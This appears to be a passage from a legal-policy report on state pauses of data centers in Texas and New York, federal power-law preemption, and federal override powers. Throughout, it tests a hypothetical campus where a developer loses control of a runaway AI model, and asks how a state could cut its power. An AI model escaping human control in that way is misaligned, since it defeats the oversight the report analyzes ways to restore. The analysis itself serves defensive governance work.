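The legislature already has a bill that might satisfy her condition. The newsletter reports that Senator Charles Perry filed Senate Bill 338 on November 12 with 15 joint authors, and that the 16 senators are a majority of the Senate. As described, the bill would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and local tax breaks from September 1, 2027, but would not pause data centers.

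The legislature meets for 140 days from January 12, so it would have to pass the bill by May 31. A moratorium that began on inauguration day would last about 19 weeks if it ended with the session, or 225 days if it lasted until the new rules took effect. The next regular session is in 2029, so if legislators passed nothing, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, lift the pause or defend a ban with no clear end. Infobae reports that Democrats will have a majority in the House, but she would still need the Senate's support, and the two chambers may disagree about data centers.

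### Can a governor bind a utility commission?

Abbott's June and August letters contain no disaster declaration and cite no statute that lets a governor halt grid connections. The August letter mentions a state budget law, but only because that law required the earlier survey. He calls his instruction a "directive". Lawyers' accounts of New York's Executive Order 62 likewise describe a governor directing departments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists the scope of the New York governor's authority to suspend permit processing as unsettled.

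The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar letter in *In re Abbott* (2022). Abbott had instructed the state's child protection agency to investigate certain medical treatments for transgender minors as possible abuse. The court found nothing in state law that required the agency to follow the governor's letter. He could state his views and the agency could consider them, but the agency remained legally responsible for its own decision. The same reasoning would probably apply to the utility commission, which gets its powers from the legislature, unless a statute gave the governor control over a particular decision.

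A lawyer for the governor could cite the state constitution, which requires the governor to ensure that officials faithfully execute the laws. This is a reasonable basis for telling a commission to enforce a statute it has neglected, such as the survey requirement, but a weaker one for telling it to withhold an approval that the statute allows. Texas also divides its executive branch among separately elected officials and appointed boards, which suggests that the constitution's drafters did not want the governor to command all of it.

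The governor's informal power is much greater. Texas governors appoint the five utility commissioners, with the Senate's consent, and choose the chair. After the 2021 winter storm, Abbott asked for the resignation of the commission's last remaining member and received it within hours. Commissioners who remember this would hesitate to refuse a public request in an election year. Gleeson told Texas Standard (2026) that he appreciated the directive and would work with ERCOT to carry it out, so the consequences of a refusal were not tested.

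Hinojosa may have a harder time because she will inherit commissioners whom Abbott chose. The Texas constitution lets governors remove only their own appointees, and only with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. Hinojosa could name a new chair, fill vacancies and threaten to support laws the commission dislikes. But if the commissioners believed the law required them to keep connecting customers, she would have no obvious way to stop them.

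New York's governor has more direct control over environmental permits, because she appoints and can replace the head of the Department of Environmental Conservation. But New York's courts have limited what a governor can do by order. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), the state's highest court struck down an order requiring many state employees to disclose their finances, because it went beyond what the legislature had enacted. But in *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), the same court upheld a program that offered voter registration forms in state offices, because it carried out a policy already in the election law.

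Executive Order 62 could fall on either side of that line. Hochul could argue that state environmental law already requires agencies to study serious impacts before they approve projects, and that her order only ensures the study comes first. Developers could reply that the legislature set deadlines for permits and did not authorize the governor to suspend them for an entire industry. The unsigned bill supports both arguments, because it shows that legislators wanted a pause, and a broader one than hers, but also suggests they thought a pause required a law.

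Hochul was more careful with the utility commission, directing its staff without claiming the power to decide for the commissioners. Her order directs the Department of Public Service to study connections and consider new charges for data centers, but the commission would still have to decide on any new class of customer.

A governor's letter cannot give an agency powers it lacks, and that matters more for an AI emergency. Abbott wrote that no additional data centers should move forward, but ERCOT stopped at 75 MW because it believed its authority ended there. In the campus example, a letter on day 60 might make the commissioners eager to help, but it would not strengthen their legal grounds for cutting the power.

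### The two pauses compared

Texas really had two pauses, so the table lists them separately.

| | New York | Texas: grid connections | Texas: environmental permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Executive order to the environmental department | Governor's letter to the utility commission and ERCOT | Governor's letter to TCEQ |
| Threshold | 50 MW | None in the letter; 75 MW in practice | None |
| Speed | Took effect on July 14 | ERCOT stopped the next step within four days | Ordered on September 21; approvals still slipping through in the following weeks |
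| Scope | Discretionary state permits to build or expand | Approval to connect to the ERCOT grid | Air and water permits, including those for off-grid sites |
| End | When a study is complete; no deadline | When the audit is complete; report due December 10 | Mid-November |
| Leaks | Complete applications, local permits, exempt uses, smaller sites | Smaller sites, off-grid sites, areas outside ERCOT | Stormwater permits, later suspended; possibly standard permits |
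| Legal challenge | None known | None known | None known |

The greatest strength of both pauses was speed. A governor's signature held up gigawatts of planned capacity in less than a week, without a hearing or vote. New York's legislature had taken most of a session to pass a bill that then sat unsigned. A direction to agencies is probably the quickest way for a state to gain time before the next generation of sites.

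The legal position is less safe than the lack of lawsuits suggests. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reported that no one had yet challenged Hochul's order but that a challenge was likely. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that a developer might argue that the order created new rules without the required rulemaking procedure, that the developer had acquired a right to finish a project it had already spent heavily on, or that the state was treating similar projects differently because of when their paperwork was complete.

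The developer whose lawsuit ended Hill County's local ban had demanded $100 million, according to The Business Journal (2026). Companies have less reason to sue a governor over a delay of a few months, because the case might outlast the pause and a company that needs permits for years to come has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the state. They would have more reason to sue over a permanent ban. After Abbott's letter, the largest companies chose to cooperate. Texas Standard reported that OpenAI promised to pay for its own infrastructure, support new sources of electricity and limit its water use, and that Meta and Google made similar statements.

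Both governors gave ordinary reasons for the pauses, unrelated to what AI models might do. Hochul's order says that everyday New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large customers need. Abbott wrote about reliable electricity, household bills, water and the effects on neighbors. These reasons helped the governors legally because the agencies already regulate those subjects.

The reasons for a pause also affect when it ends. Developers can address concerns about cost and water by paying more and using better cooling, and many have offered to. Once they do, the state has little reason to withhold their permits, no matter how capable AI models have become in the meantime.

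Neither state shut down a running data center. New York had more than 130 in operation when Hochul signed her order, which covers only construction and expansion. Abbott's August directive also left existing sites alone, according to Linklaters. The closest either pause came to affecting a running site was in Texas, where operators who did not complete the water survey could have faced prosecution and lost the right to renew a state water permit.

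## How far does federal electricity law limit the states?

Federal electricity law lets states decide whether anyone may sell retail power to a data center. It puts most of the high-voltage grid under federal control, with Texas as the main exception, and lets the US energy secretary order power plants to run in an emergency. A state that wanted to halt a data center would do best to act on the data center's retail service or power plant without interfering with the grid operator's work.

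In August 2026, the governor of Texas got ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to stop processing connections. A governor of Indiana or Pennsylvania could not give the same instruction to PJM, the regional grid operator, because FERC, the federal energy regulator, oversees PJM's rules.

### What the Federal Power Act divides

In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not set the price of power that one of its utilities sold to a company in Massachusetts. As a result, no regulator had authority over such sales. Congress filled the gap in 1935 with the Federal Power Act, which gives a federal commission, now FERC, authority over transmission and wholesale sales (sales to a buyer that will resell the power) in interstate commerce. States kept authority over retail sales, local distribution and power plants.

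Courts treat nearly all high-voltage transmission outside ERCOT, Alaska and Hawaii as interstate, even if the plant and the customer are in the same county, because power from many states mixes on the same connected wires.

In June 2026 FERC applied this division to large loads in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM. States will continue to regulate the terms of retail sales to large customers, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the projects. FERC claimed exclusive authority over the studies that determine whether the transmission system can carry a new load and what upgrades it needs, because federal transmission rates include the cost of those upgrades.

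The example campus gets its 700 MW of grid power through both the federal and state systems. Its utility may buy some of that power at wholesale and bring it in over high-voltage lines, both of which the federal government regulates. The state regulates the utility's retail sale to the campus. It also regulates the turbines that supply the other 300 MW, because they are generating plants.

### When a state order crosses the line

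Preemption takes two forms. Field preemption bars states from regulating a subject that Congress has reserved to the federal government. Under conflict preemption, a state order fails if nobody could obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's purpose. Two 2016 Supreme Court cases show where the federal field ends.

The first, *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, concerned demand response, in which grid operators pay customers to use less electricity at busy times. FERC had required operators to pay those customers the same price a generator would get for supplying the power. Power companies objected that FERC was regulating retail customers. The Court upheld the rule by six votes to two, because the payments directly affected wholesale prices and FERC had regulated only the wholesale market. Any effect on retail customers was incidental. The justices also gave weight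 to each state's power to forbid its own customers to take part.

In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Maryland program to attract a new gas plant. Maryland thought PJM's auction prices were too low to attract one, so it required utilities to guarantee the developer a fixed price, whatever the auction price, as long as the plant sold its capacity in the auction. The Court found that Maryland had in effect set a wholesale rate, which federal law bars states from doing even when they have good reasons for wanting a plant. The Court left states free to encourage plants in other ways, such as tax breaks or land grants, if the help did not depend on wholesale sales.

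Shutting down a 700-megawatt customer would reduce demand and might lower wholesale prices in the area, but in *Hughes* the Supreme Court accepted incidental effects like that when a state regulates something within its own authority. A year earlier, in the natural gas case *Oneok v. Learjet*, the Court had also asked what a state law was aimed at. An order to stop a dangerous model is not aimed at wholesale rates. Federal law would be much more likely to preempt a state rule that set a special wholesale price for power bound for AI companies, or that forbade generators to offer that power in PJM's market.

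### What became of the Energy Department's request

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of how large customers connect to the interstate transmission system, which utilities and states had mostly handled. Wright used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule that FERC must consider but need not adopt. According to FERC, the proposal, in docket RM26-4-000, generally covered customers above 20 MW. The law firm White & Case says the department asserted that FERC already had jurisdiction over these connections. If FERC had agreed, states would have lost some of their control over the second stage of a project.

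Wright wanted final action by April 30, 2026. Two weeks before that date, FERC said it would act by the end of June, as Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* reported. On June 18, instead of a rule, it issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. Each operator had to show that its existing rules for large loads were adequate or propose changes. The orders define a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69 kilovolts and not sharing its connection with a power plant. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, reported that FERC did less than the Trump administration wanted.

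FERC did not reject the department's theory outright, writing that it did not need to settle its authority over other aspects of large-load connections "at this time". It could still claim more authority later, so the present division between federal and state power may change.

By early December 2026, FERC had not adopted a national rule. The original docket remained open for possible action in regions outside the six grid operators' territories, such as much of the Southeast. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), all six operators had filed proposals and the comment periods were still open. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large customer's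 request.

No one is known to have challenged the June orders in court. The orders contain mostly preliminary findings, which give a court little to review. The law firm Willkie points out in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that proceeding operator by operator exposes FERC to less litigation than issuing a national rule would. Lawsuits are more likely once FERC approves the new tariffs.

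A related case about data centers connected directly to power plants is further along. FERC told PJM in December 2025 to create new transmission services for them and largely upheld that decision in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Parties that still object can now go to a federal appeals court. In July, PJM asked for 90 more days to carry out parts of the June decision, and FERC issued its *Notice of Extension of Time* (2026) in August.

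Once one of the new federal tariffs sets a deadline for a study, a state planning a pause on new facilities could not lawfully order the grid operator or the transmission owner to stop work on it, because the company could not obey both the order and the tariff. The state could instead let the study finish and then refuse the permits or retail service that the project needs next. New York's pause already works roughly this way, since it delays environmental permits but not the grid operator's studies.

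### Who decides which customers lose power

The best recent evidence for state authority is FERC's October 9, 2026 rejection of PJM's plan to cut off large new data centers first in a shortage. According to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), the plan covered sites of 50 MW or more without new generating capacity of their own and would have started on June 1, 2027.

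FERC objected that under its large load interconnection plan, PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", which is a decision for the states. FERC also found that the plan might discriminate against large loads (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

A state could cite this decision to defend an order against a single data center. If the choice of which retail customers lose power belongs to the states and not to a federally regulated grid operator, a utility will have trouble arguing that federal law prevents a state from making it. But the decision concerned power shortages, and FERC has not ruled on whether a state may cut off a customer because of the computing it does.

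FERC let PJM create a registry of large loads, which took effect on October 12. It will record each site's location, its source of capacity and how quickly its demand will grow, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. State officials with access to the registry could find a large campus more easily, though they would need another source to learn what AI models it was training.

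### Why Texas is different

ERCOT's grid is not synchronized with the large eastern and western grids. A few links can carry limited amounts of power between them by converting it to direct current and back. Electricity that companies generate, sell and use within ERCOT is therefore not in interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act. FERC cites wholesale sales within ERCOT as an example of what Congress left to the states.

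Texas utilities have worked hard to keep this independence. One night in May 1976, a utility that wanted to be part of an interstate system sent power from Texas into Oklahoma for a few hours. Other Texas utilities disconnected from it to avoid coming under federal regulation too.

Because of this separation, Texas can control the wholesale market, the high-voltage lines and the connection studies, in addition to using the retail powers that every state has. FERC sent none of its June orders to ERCOT. Abbott's halt could therefore stop the study process itself, and the dispute over his letter is about Texas law.

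Texas utilities must still follow national reliability standards, and the energy secretary has issued emergency orders to ERCOT several times. FERC also has its usual authority in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT, so a developer who wanted federal protection for its connection study would have a reason to build there.

### Tennessee and a federal power company

Tennessee has less control than most states because a federal corporation, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), supplies most of its electricity. Congress created TVA in 1933. TVA sells power directly to some large industrial customers and to about 150 city-owned and cooperative utilities, which resell it to homes and businesses. The president appoints TVA's board with the Senate's consent, and the board sets TVA's rates. The state utility commission has no say in those rates, and FERC doesn't ordinarily regulate them either, because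 the Federal Power Act exempts government bodies from most of its provisions.

A state cannot regulate a federal body unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require federal facilities, including TVA power plants, to get state air permits. Congress changed the law for air pollution the following year, but it has not given states a similar power to tell TVA which customers to serve.

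Tennessee's emergency statute, which expressly grants the power to limit electric distribution, would therefore be much more effective against some data centers than others. If the example campus bought its 700 MW from a city utility, the governor could order that utility to cut off the power, because the city is created by state law. The city might object that the order breached its contract with TVA. If the campus bought directly from TVA, the governor could ask TVA to cut off the power but could not order it to.

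TVA's board must approve new loads above 100 MW, and in November 2024 it approved 150 MW for xAI's first Memphis data center. If the board wanted to keep frontier AI off its system, it could begin by refusing such requests, but federal appointees would be making that decision.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in wartime or in an emergency caused by a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". The secretary does not have to give notice or hold a hearing first. An order that conflicts with an environmental law lasts at most 90 days unless the secretary renews it, and companies that obey it are not liable for the resulting violation.

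The Energy Department used this power for PJM in October 2026, when unusually warm weather coincided with planned maintenance. Order 202-26-50 ran from October 13 to 16 and let PJM decide which of the specified power plants had to run and how much they had to produce. PJM could also call on backup generators as a last resort before the most serious level of grid emergency, according to T&D World. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

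Much of that capacity belongs to data centers. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department explicitly authorized ERCOT to have data centers and other large sites run their backup generators. Federal officials have so far treated these sites as a source of spare electricity in an emergency, but a state trying to stop an AI model would want the generators off.

The secretary has also ordered power facilities to run against a state's wishes. In 2003 the department ordered the use of an undersea power cable between Connecticut and Long Island that Connecticut's regulators had kept idle because parts of it were not buried deeply enough. In 2005 it ordered a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, to restart to protect Washington, D.C.'s power supply. The plant had closed after the state's environmental agency demanded action on its pollution. In May 2025, just before the J.H. Campbell coal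 plant in Michigan was due to close, Wright ordered it to stay open, and he then renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general challenged it in court.

In all three cases the department claimed that the public might otherwise run short of electricity. An order to restore power to the example campus would be much harder to justify, because disconnecting 700 MW leaves more electricity for other customers. In *Richmond Power & Light v. FERC* (1978), a federal appeals court described section 202(c) as aimed at times when demand exceeds supply. The department would have to argue that "other causes" includes a state cutting off one customer, or that one customer's loss of power is a shortage. Neither argument seems strong. The secretary would also be ordering retail delivery, whereas past orders have mostly concerned power plants and transmission.

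A federal order with a weak legal basis might still keep the power on long enough to finish the training run. Anyone who challenges a section 202(c) order normally has to ask the department to reconsider first, and the department can take 30 days to answer. If the state cut the power on day 60 and the secretary ordered it restored on day 61, the state might not get a full court hearing until after day 91, and the run would end around day 101. The state could ask the appeals court to step in sooner, but the utility would probably obey the federal order in the meantime, because a valid federal order overrides a state one and the utility's lawyers would not want to risk assuming this one was invalid.

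### Testing three state acts

The table considers only federal electricity law. A state official would also need authority under state law, which for a shutdown is often doubtful.

| State act | On a grid that FERC supervises | Within ERCOT | Where TVA supplies the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse retail service to a new data center | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if a local utility would serve it; not if TVA would |
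| Order a utility to cut off one customer | Probably allowed if the order concerns retail service | Allowed, subject to reliability standards | Perhaps allowed against a local utility; not against TVA |
| Bar a private on-site plant from supplying a data center | Allowed if the plant's wholesale sales are left alone | Allowed | Allowed |

Refusing retail service is the safest of the three. A developer might try to avoid the refusal by buying wholesale power and having it sent over federally regulated lines. But the Federal Power Act forbids FERC to order transmission directly to the final consumer, and PJM's tariff offers transmission service to a retail customer only if the state requires it or the utility volunteers. Where one utility has the exclusive right to sell power, the developer would have no lawful seller. A state that lets customers choose their supplier would probably have to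 change its own law first.

An order to cut off one existing customer needs more careful drafting. The campus probably draws its 700 MW over high-voltage lines, where federal reliability standards apply. If the order required the utility to disconnect the campus immediately, without warning the grid operator, the utility could argue that it could not obey both the order and a federal standard. The state could avoid that conflict by setting a deadline of a few hours and telling the utility to coordinate the reduction with the grid operator.

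In a state with retail choice, the campus might also have its own transmission service under a federal tariff. A state order ending that service would be open to legal challenge. The state would have clearer authority to end only the supplier's right to sell power to the campus, but the electricity would keep flowing until somebody opened a switch, and the switch's owner might want a federal regulator's approval first. The state's position is simpler where one utility provides both power and delivery as a single retail service.

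The Act gives states more room to issue the third order, which would bar the turbines from supplying the campus, because it leaves the regulation of generating plants to them. In its decision on data centers beside power plants, FERC affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over where generators are built and the terms of retail sales, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. If the company that owns the turbines sells power to a separate company that owns the computers, that is a retail sale, and the state decides who may make it. If one company owns both, there may be no sale to forbid, and the state would have to rely on its authority over the plant.

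If the turbines also sell spare power to the grid, the state could still bar them from supplying the campus, but it should not forbid the wholesale sales or set their price, which FERC regulates. The energy secretary could order the turbines to run in a shortage. The state could accept that order and still keep the computers disconnected, because the electricity could go to the public grid.

Some on-site plants have extra federal protection. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 favors cogeneration plants, which make both electricity and useful heat. FERC's rules generally require utilities to sell backup power to qualifying plants. A data center whose turbines also powered its cooling system might qualify, and its owner could then argue that the state may not order the utility to refuse all service to the site.

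The state might find it easier to cut off the turbines' gas, depending on who supplies it. State regulators have authority over local gas companies. But if the campus takes its gas directly from an interstate pipeline, the federal Natural Gas Act puts the pipeline under FERC, and the pipeline company generally needs FERC's approval before it abandons a service. The state would then have to stop the turbines at the site.

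## Could Congress or the president override a state's halt?

Congress could override a state's halt on data centers by passing a law, but had not done so by early December 2026. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal officials could still try to use defense powers, federal land and government contracts to keep particular data centers running.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states on December 2 as still regulating AI without comprehensive federal legislation. A state planning a halt therefore has to consider federal electricity law, but not a general federal AI statute. That could change, because members of both parties have written bills that would block some state AI laws.

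### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The ban did not mention data centers, so whether it covered them depended on its definition of an AI system, which included any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operated at least partly using AI. *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, from Center for American Progress Action, the political arm of a liberal think tank, argues that this definition covered AI chips and the data centers that house them. The bill spared state laws that streamline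 permitting and zoning, and the group thinks that exception would make sense only if the ban reached physical construction. The National Conference of State Legislatures similarly warned Congress that the ban would undercut state authority over the "permitting, construction and operation" of data centers. On that reading, the ban would have blocked shutdowns as well as pauses.

The ban could reasonably be read more narrowly. In a list with data systems and tools, "utility" probably means a small program, not an electric company. A building doesn't obviously operate "using" AI just because the chips inside it run AI models. The ban exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems, so a state could probably have paused grid connections for every new customer above 75 MW, including factories. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in 2025 that states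 could keep using consumer protection laws that did not target AI specifically, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. New York's pause names data centers, so it would have been harder to defend as a general law.

The ban also applied only to models and systems "entered into interstate commerce". The state could argue that an unreleased model on the example campus had not entered commerce. The developer would answer that the hardware counted as an AI system and had come from other states. Center for American Progress Action notes that private companies could have sued to enforce the ban, so states would have faced lawsuits while judges interpreted it.

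### The three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from legislating on how companies build AI systems, but let them regulate how people use those systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

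A pause based on grid costs would probably have survived the draft, because it regulates land and electricity. An order to end the campus's training run would have been much harder to defend, since training is how developers build models. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk included harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, which is what the state fears on the campus. To reduce that risk, the draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Those duties might have made a loss of control less likely, but they would not have shut down a campus where control had already been lost.

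The freeze soon met opposition from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it on June 16. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," one of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later told the panel that Keith covered.

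The full draft appears to have gone no further. On July 23 its two sponsors introduced a narrower bill from the same framework, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would bar states from imposing new obligations for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. An order to shut down a data center does not clearly fall under any of these. The House sent the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September 9.

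On November 19 Trahan proposed weakening the bill's preemption further, so that it would displace only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December 1. If both chambers don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

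Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes if every member voted, so Democrats cannot pass an AI law over President Trump's veto without Republican votes. Trump needs Democratic votes to get a preemption law. Analysts expect gridlock, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026), though the two sides could still agree on a narrow measure.

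Congress could end a state's pause by giving developers a federal right to build without the state permit, which is how preemption normally works. It could not order the Texas environmental agency to issue permits, because the Supreme Court has held, most recently in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), that Congress cannot order a state to regulate in a particular way.

### Why an executive order is not enough

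After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump tried to limit state AI laws through federal agencies. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of "global AI dominance". It also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

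The order's exception for data centers does little to protect a state from a lawsuit. Trump told two advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not to propose overriding lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The exception limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress, and they may still propose general permitting reforms. It does not restrict the task force, which could sue if the attorney general considered a data center pause to be a state AI law that conflicted with the president's policy.

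An executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself displace state law, so the administration would have to win in court to override a state's halt. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself take precedence over state law. Federal regulations can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them.

The Supreme Court applied this principle to a president's instruction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners, including one on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to carry out the ruling, and Texas's courts refused. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the memorandum did not bind the state courts because neither a treaty nor a statute gave the president that power.

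The task force would therefore need to show that the state had broken an existing federal law. There is no federal AI safety statute to cite, so it would probably rely on the Constitution's Commerce Clause to challenge a data center pause. The Federal Trade Commission raised a different theory in July 2026, when it voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The executive order called for the statement to address state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs, and those laws have little to do with gas turbines or grid connections.

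No court had ruled on these arguments by the end of November. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it in May with a weaker law before any judge decided the cases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already delayed the original law once, so it might have replaced it even without the lawsuits.

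The White House has also discouraged state laws without going to court. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. A governor planning a halt can expect similar letters and threats to federal grants, even if the legal case against the halt is weak.

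### Two nuclear cases about motive

If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government, states would still regulate land and electricity, so a court would have to decide whether a data center pause was really about land and electricity or about AI. The closest precedent is nuclear power, where Congress has long reserved radiation safety to federal regulators while leaving states to decide what power plants they need.

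In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a working way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two utilities sued. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with them that a state could not block plants because of fears about radiation. But it upheld the pause because California had given an economic reason. Without a permanent place for the waste, spent fuel could fill a plant's storage and force it to close, leaving customers to pay for it.

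The justices declined to look for a hidden motive. They reasoned that legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and that California could have refused each new plant on economic grounds anyway. The state's purpose mattered because the federal statute preserves state regulation for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards". If Congress wrote an AI law without similar wording, a state's economic reasons might count for less.

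The ruling helps a state seeking a pause much more than one seeking a shutdown. The Court stressed that California was not trying to regulate how nuclear plants were built or run, which the state could not have done even for economic reasons. If Congress created a federal license for frontier training runs, a state order against a licensed run might fail regardless of the state's reason.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by six votes to three. A company that wanted to mine there argued that the state was really worried about radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal law covers. But federal nuclear regulation does not cover mining on private land. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges should not search for improper motives when a state regulates something Congress left to it. Only two justices joined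 his opinion. Three more voted for Virginia but thought he had said more about motive than the case required.

A refusal to connect new data centers to the grid resembles Virginia's mining ban because it prevents an activity that Congress might regulate by stopping an earlier step that Congress left to the states. Gorsuch's reasoning would protect such a refusal even if everyone knew that officials feared AI, but a majority of the Supreme Court has never adopted that reasoning. A careful state would therefore want a real reason based on cost or reliability, and evidence for it.

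A court may, however, find that the state's stated reason is a pretext. This happened to Vermont, which passed a law in 2006 requiring legislative approval for the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to operate beyond March 2012. When legislators discussed the legal limits on what they could do, one suggested finding another word for safety. The state defended the law on economic and other grounds, but in 2013 a federal appeals court read the legislative record, concluded that the main concern had been radiation safety, and struck the law down.

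Lawyers for a data center would look for similar remarks in emails and speeches. They would also check whether the order fits its stated purpose. A pause based on grid costs should cover a cryptocurrency mine that uses as much power as an AI campus, and should end when developers have paid for the grid upgrades. An order that covered only frontier AI, or stayed in force after developers had paid, would look like AI regulation.

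The 2026 pauses would probably pass this test, since New York and Texas based them on real concerns about electricity and water. A halt of the example campus would have far more difficulty passing. If the governor cited grid costs on day 60, a few hours after the developer reported losing control, nobody would believe that was the reason, because the campus had cost the grid just as much on day 59.

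The table compares four possible orders. It covers only federal AI laws, and its last two columns describe laws that Congress has not passed.

| State order and reason | Today | If Congress reserved AI safety to itself | If Congress revived the 2025 moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for all new large loads, because of grid cost | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed as a general law |
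| Pause for new data centers only, because of grid cost | Allowed | Probably allowed if the reason is real | Doubtful, because it singles out data centers |
| Pause for new frontier AI sites, because of AI danger | Allowed | Probably preempted | Probably preempted |
| Shutdown of the example campus, because of the runaway model | Allowed | Probably preempted unless Congress made an exception | Probably preempted |

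A state that wants to keep its emergency options open has good reason to ask for an exception in any federal AI safety law. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would preserve stricter state laws, so the state might not need a separate exception under that bill.

### How federal officials could keep a site running

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize certain contracts needed for national defense. Most of its powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them. The act also protects companies from damages or penalties for obeying a federal order. If the Defense Department had a contract for computing on the example campus, it could order the operator to prioritize that work. The operator could then argue that it cannot obey both that order and the state's shutdown order, and that the state cannot fine it for obeying the federal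 one.

Presidents have used the act in ways that could undercut a state's halt. In January 2001 Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush made gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, which was running out of money. A similar order could keep fuel flowing to the campus's turbines. In April 2020, after COVID-19 outbreaks had closed several large meat plants, Trump signed an order under the act meant to keep such plants open. The Agriculture Department appears never to have issued a binding order to a plant, so courts did not have to decide whether such an order would override a state health order.

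The state would have a good counterargument, because the act sets priorities among contracts and does not expressly cancel state safety laws. A judge might also doubt that Congress meant a power over purchasing to protect a computer system that its developer could not control.

Federal land could give a data center stronger protection from a state halt, depending on the site. On many older military bases, states gave up their authority long ago, and most state laws passed since then do not apply unless Congress allows them. On ordinary public land, state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to rule out a state permit requirement for a private company mining in a national forest.

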